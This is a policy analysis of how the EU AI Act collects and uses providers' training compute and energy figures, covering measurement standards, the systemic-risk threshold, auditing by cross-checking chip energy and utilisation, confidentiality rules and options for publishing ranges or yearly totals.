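The Act could also produce a common method through standards. Article 40 requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies for documents on AI's resource use. The Bundesnetzagentur describes these documents as still outstanding, and they may not contain a method for the Form. Under the clause, as quoted by France's telecoms regulator Arcep (2025), they must cover reporting processes that improve AI systems' resource performance and the "energy-efficient development" of general-purpose models. A standard could meet that requirement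 with advice on saving electricity. The Commission's first progress report isn't due until August 2028, though White & Case note that it may recommend binding measures.

The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists several standardised methods for measuring AI's energy use or emissions, but they measure different things, and the Act doesn't oblige providers to use any of them. Chiusi's *The EU’s empty promises on sustainable border AI* reports that a Commission spokesperson told the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch that there were no standardised methods. That statement is too strong if it means that no one has written any.

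| Document | What it would fix |
|---|---|
| ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135, international and European telecoms standards | The life-cycle boundary, from raw materials to training and use |
| IEEE P7100, from the engineers' association IEEE | Units for energy, water, carbon and compute, and how to separate AI work from other jobs on shared equipment |
| AFNOR Spec 2314, from France's standards body | Calculation methods, and how companies should word environmental claims |
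| Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI, from the Green Software Foundation | Carbon per unit of work, using the local grid's emissions and ignoring offsets |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 and CEN/CLC/TR 18145, international and European technical reports | Shared vocabulary and possible metrics, as groundwork for later standards |

IEEE P7100 looks closest to what the Form needs. It covers training, reports kilowatt-hours and FLOP per kilowatt-hour, and deals with shared equipment, which is the main obstacle for a firm that rents part of a data centre. The telecoms standards better suit a full environmental assessment. They express results in impact categories such as climate change, so a reader might have to search for the training electricity figure.

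The Green Software Foundation presents its specification as the measurement method that the regulation lacks. The specification would rule out market-based emissions figures of zero. But it produces a rate of carbon emissions, and a regulator would still need the energy figure, in megawatt-hours, from which that rate is calculated.

The European technical report *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) has a chapter on energy resources and AI. However, a technical report is background for standards writers, and a provider can't comply with it as it could with a standard.

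### Free choice of method

There are good reasons not to impose a method too early. Training changes quickly, and a rule that required the short formula would have missed most of the compute in the earlier reinforcement learning example. Providers also have different data. Some may have a meter on every rack while others have only a cloud bill, and a rule that required rack meters would leave the second group with nothing to enter. Jugel also mentioned cost, which matters more to a small provider than to Google. The method notes in the Form let the AI Office see which methods providers can manage before it picks one.

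However, letting providers choose their method allows large differences between identical runs. If two providers each had a run like the one for Llama 3.1 405B, and one counted only the chips while the other counted a whole site with an average PUE, their entries would differ by a factor of 2.2, and each could defend its figure. Providers also have a motive to choose the lower figure because, as White & Case point out, energy consumption is one of the factors that can lead to a model's classification as a systemic risk. A 100-word method note may show which method was used, but it often won't contain enough detail to recalculate the figure on another basis.

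The case for giving providers freedom is persuasive for how they measure energy, but much less so for what they include. Providers can use meters, sensors or formulas if they give an honest margin of error with each figure. The choice of what to include doesn't depend on technology in the same way, and the Commission could set rules for it without waiting for its study. It could ask for the electricity used by the servers, with PUE given separately as Ebert and colleagues recommend, and limit the main figure to the jobs that count towards training compute. Providers would list other runs and any parent model on separate lines. A provider with only a cloud bill could still estimate each entry, and the gap between the figures from the two providers with identical runs would no longer be more than twice the gap in their electricity use.

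## What regulators gain from figures the public cannot see

A shared method would make providers' figures easier to compare, but mainly for officials, because the completed documents stay confidential. The figures are most useful to officials for deciding whether a model counts as a systemic risk. They are less useful in an audit, because the provider supplies every number the auditor compares. They are least useful for energy policy, because they leave out most of what a grid planner needs.

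### Finding systemic-risk models

The European Commission receives one compute figure without requesting it. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. If that estimate is over the threshold, the two weeks start then. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the provider estimated it. The Commission's list of contents for the notification doesn't include energy.

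A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, even after release, because the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning six months later, the total exceeds the threshold and the provider has to notify the Commission.

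Notification can give the AI Office a figure before the model exists, and months before anyone outside the company could estimate it. That figure should be within 30% of the true value, while even the better outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The compute figure also matters after the provider notifies the Commission. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP probably has a better chance than one trained with 2 × 10^26. The stricter duties apply while the Commission decides.

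The Commission can designate a model itself if the provider doesn't notify it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it first needs a reason to suspect that the model exceeds the compute threshold. With the providers' own figures, the AI Office could settle the status of any of Epoch AI's 22 uncertain models, except those whose 30% margin of error includes the threshold.

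Outside estimates like Epoch AI's are one of the few ways the AI Office can decide which firms to ask for information. It has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler. As developers remove figures from their model cards, outside estimates get worse and the AI Office has fewer leads.

### Auditing the figures

An official can check a provider's compute, energy and chip type against each other, because a chip can do only so many operations with a given amount of electricity. For example, an official could compare the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and used 21,600 megawatt-hours for the chips alone, all of them H100s.

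At 700 watts each, 21,600 megawatt-hours would run H100s for a total of 30.9 million hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 seconds. At their peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The reported compute is 35% of that, which is a plausible utilisation. The next table repeats the calculation for the same compute with other energy figures.

| Reported chip energy | Implied utilisation | What an official might conclude |
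|---|---|---|
| 37,400 MWh | 20% | Possible, but the figure may cover more than the chips |
| 21,600 MWh | 35% | Plausible |
| 12,500 MWh | 60% | Plausible for a very efficient run |
| 7,200 MWh | 104% | Impossible for H100s in 16-bit arithmetic |

The last row has a third of the original energy. A chip working near its peak speed draws close to its rated power, so the chips are unlikely to have run for more hours on the same electricity by drawing much less than 700 watts. The figure would make sense if the provider had trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed and lowers the implied utilisation to 52%, if some of the chips were a newer type, or if the energy figure left out one of several sites. The official would have to ask, because the compute entry doesn't show the number format.

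Rounding can produce false alarms. Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours are 1.285 million chip-days, which a provider may round to 1 × 10^6 on the Form. Dividing 21,600 megawatt-hours by the rounded figure gives 900 watts per chip, well above the H100's rating. An official might conclude that the energy figure covers whole servers, when the excess comes only from rounding. Asking for the unrounded chip-days would avoid this.

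Comparing reported compute with reported energy and chip-days is much better at finding mistakes than at finding deliberate understatement. Suppose a provider used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation, which takes about 6,900 megawatt-hours, but reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the 10^25 threshold. If it reports the energy honestly, the implied utilisation is 26%, which is low but believable. If it also understates the energy and chip-days by the same proportion, the implied utilisation is 40% and the figures look normal.

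To catch that, an official needs records from someone other than the provider, such as invoices from a cloud company. According to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, the Commission can request the provider's documentation and any additional information necessary to assess compliance, so the AI Office isn't limited to the Form's fields. A German data centre's yearly statement of a customer's energy use would be particularly useful, because the operator has no obvious reason to understate it. Job logs are less independent, but they can show whether the provider left out work that counts, such as generating private synthetic data.

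### Revising thresholds and planning for energy

The Commission can adjust the systemic-risk threshold through a delegated act. It should be able to see from notifications how many models are above 10^25 FLOP and how many would remain if it raised the threshold to 10^26. Outside forecasts of these counts have varied greatly. The AI Office could also compare compute with test results across many models to see how quickly the compute needed for a given ability is falling.

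Notifications would be little help if the Commission wanted to lower the threshold, because they don't cover models below 10^25. The Commission would have to collect figures from the providers of those models, and some open-source developers have no duty to record them. This gap matters because highly capable models are more likely to be below the threshold as compute requirements fall.

Energy policy needs information that the Form's compute and energy fields don't cover: where the model was trained, which a grid planner would need to know, and how much electricity it uses in operation. Adding up every provider's training figures would give an estimate of the energy used to train models sold in the EU, wherever the training happened. That estimate would be useful for climate research but not for deciding where to build a power line.

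The sum of 20 providers' figures can be more accurate than a typical entry, because the errors partly cancel out if they are independent. However, adding more entries doesn't remove a bias that the providers share. If most of them reported only the chips' electricity, the total would still be too low.

### What limits the AI Office

The AI Office automatically receives compute and energy figures only through notifications. It has to request any others and justify each request. This is easy to do when officials doubt a particular provider's figures. A yearly request to every provider would be easier to justify for revising the threshold, which the Act empowers the Commission to do, than for planning electricity supply.

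The AI Office also depends on each provider's own method until the Commission sets a common one, so officials may have to recalculate figures before comparing them. The office has limited staff for this. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials who receive the figures to keep them confidential. According to the European Commission, this protects intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as public safety and security. However, outside researchers can't repeat the AI Office's calculations. If an official mistakes a chip-only figure for a whole-site one, probably only the provider could notice, and it would have little reason to object if the mistake favoured it.

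### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for digital policy, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

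A Commission spokesman said the questionnaires were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of a Euronews report, names OpenAI and Anthropic and says the AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures about recent security incidents insufficient.

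None of these accounts mentions compute or energy. The word "mostly" allows for other subjects, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published the questions, so it isn't publicly known whether the requests covered either figure. The subjects Virkkunen listed suggest that neither was a priority.

The AI Office may have obtained figures in other ways. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the office has received information from providers since 2025 and holds "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The office prefers these dialogues to formal powers, which it may use when dialogue isn't enough. A provider could therefore have explained its compute estimate in detail without any public record of it. According to Euractiv, if a provider ignores a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

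The Commission's draft procedural rules, published on 12 October 2026, change little for these figures. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the rules cover AI systems built on a model from the same company, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They set out who can read the case file, how the Commission protects business secrets, and how long it has to impose a fine. The basic period is five years, and any of six kinds of investigative step can restart it, up to a limit of ten years. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

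That draft does not cover a model provider's documentation. A compute figure could still be included in such a case file if the company had built the system on its own model, but the company's opponents or rivals wouldn't gain general access to it. The 2025 guidelines said that separate acts would specify how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and fines their providers.

### Data-centre reporting as a test

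The EU already collects confidential energy figures from data centres, which gives some idea of what to expect from confidential model figures. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a 2024 law prevents the Commission and national governments from sharing data on individual sites and allows the Commission to publish only totals. Technology companies had campaigned for the restriction to protect their business interests.

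Confidentiality hasn't produced complete reporting. Only 36% of data centres had reported their energy use by June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU tells Big Tech*). The published total for 2025 was 20.7 terawatt-hours. Agence Europe's *European Commission says development of AI, cloud computing and digital infrastructures* quotes a Commission spokesperson's estimate that data centres account for about 3% of electricity demand. For the EU, that would be roughly 75 terawatt-hours. The two figures may not cover the same sites, but the published total probably leaves out most of the sector's consumption. The reported 26% growth in electricity use could also be partly due to more sites reporting.

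In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information. It accused the Commission of keeping the public from seeing how much power and water each site uses. The convention's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible.

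Data centres may have to disclose more than they do now under a Commission proposal, according to *The EU will force data centers to disclose how much water* (Hale, 2026). A new label would grade sites from A to G on energy efficiency, water use and clean power. Lighthouse Reports objects that the label would still hide total consumption, and it calls the use of ratios a choice that favours the industry. The objection is sound for anyone estimating a site's climate impact, because a very efficient site can still use a great deal of electricity.

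The complaint could also affect AI models, because training energy is arguably environmental information and a finding against the Commission would make it harder to defend keeping every figure secret. But the complaint concerns the rules for data centres, and the AI Act has a separate confidentiality rule for model providers' documentation.

### Could site data check model figures?

Even if the AI Office could see site-level data, it could rarely use it to check a frontier model's energy entry against the electricity its data centre used. The AI Act covers providers wherever they train, but the EU's reporting duty for data centres covers only those in the EU, and the largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States.

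Even for a model trained in the EU, the site's total would only set an upper limit on the energy used for training. Suppose a site used 50,000 megawatt-hours in a year and a provider reports 20,000 for a run there. The true value could be 35,000 and still be consistent with the site's total, so a provider with a reason to understate its energy use could easily do so undetected. Comparing the two figures would be informative only if the site had done almost nothing else, or if the operator had divided the total among its customers.

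The operator's record for one customer is therefore more useful than the site's total, whether public or confidential. A provider that trains abroad can get the same kind of record from its cloud company, and the AI Office can ask the provider for it without waiting for data-centre law to change.

### Publication or secrecy

The best argument for publishing model figures is that more people could check them. Outsiders comparing public numbers have uncovered much of what is known about errors in voluntary figures, such as the mismatch between the GPU-hours and energy for Apertus. The AI Office could make the same comparisons for confidential entries, but it has a small staff with many other duties.

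Publication would also help researchers, who could replace estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten with providers' own figures, and measure more reliably how quickly training is becoming more efficient. One objection is that publishing figures calculated in different ways would invite misleading rankings. That is a good reason to settle what the energy figure includes first and to publish the method notes too, but not to keep the figures secret permanently, because the same differences already make voluntary figures hard to compare.

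Customer choice is a weaker argument for publication. A company choosing between two models might care about their climate impact, but the electricity used to run the model would often matter more than the company's share of the electricity used to train it. Publishing the Form's training entries could even steer customers towards a distilled model whose figure leaves out its parent model's training.

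Companies' main argument for secrecy is that it protects trade secrets. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2503310326*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that a version of the Code asking for detailed parameter counts, compute and energy figures could put intellectual property and security at risk. Another submission, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, points out that providers will have to track training compute anyway, partly to derive their energy consumption. Publishing the figures would add little work, so the case for secrecy depends on what they would reveal.

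A rounded compute or energy total reveals much less than parameter and token counts do. If the Commission published figures for every provider, no company would put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing alone, as it might under voluntary disclosure. Leading developers would still lose more than followers, because their figures are worth more to rivals.

A notification can reveal a planned model months before release, so publishing it immediately would alert competitors to a large training run under way. Waiting until a year after release would remove most of that risk. Someone studying long-term trends would lose little, but a customer choosing a model would often get the figure too late.

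The location and power supply of a training site are more sensitive for security than a total in FLOP or megawatt-hours. Security could still justify withholding some figures, for instance for an unreleased model with dangerous abilities, but it doesn't justify treating every model the same way.

The Ombudswoman criticised blanket secrecy in a case about the social media platform X. A journalist had asked the Commission for X's 2023 risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access* reports that the Commission refused to assess the report for release, citing X's commercial interests, an investigation and an audit. The Ombudswoman found maladministration because the Commission had relied on a general presumption against disclosure without examining the report itself, according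 to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

Someone could request a provider's compute and energy entries in the same way. The cases differ because X had already published a censored version of its report, while the AI Act doesn't require providers to publish their model documentation. Even so, the Commission could defend its decision more easily if it examined each entry separately. It might reasonably withhold a token count and release an energy total from the same Form.

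### Ranges and yearly totals

The Commission could give the public useful information without publishing the full figures. The simplest option is to publish a compute range for each systemic-risk model. The Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets, and the ranges could be added to that list.

The ranges would have to be fairly narrow. A public range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would put Llama 3.1 405B together with models that used more than twice as much compute. Splitting that range at 3 × 10^25 would be more informative. The narrower ranges would improve greatly on an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 31, but only modestly on one within a factor of 3. A 30% error could still put some models near a boundary in the wrong range, so the list should mark those as uncertain.

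Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models shows that at least one leading developer is willing to publish an upper limit, though a range for each model would have revealed more.

For energy, a yearly total would be safer to publish than a range for each model. The Commission could publish the electricity used to train all the models released that year, along with how many providers gave a figure and how many wrote "N/A". Without those counts, readers could mistake an incomplete total for low consumption, as with data centres. If only two or three developers accounted for most of the total, each could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the others. The Commission could avoid this by combining several years or more types of model.

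Publishing energy totals wouldn't let anyone check an individual provider, and the Commission couldn't calculate a meaningful total while some entries cover only chips and others cover whole sites. It could publish compute ranges sooner, because its guidelines already define what cumulative training compute should include.
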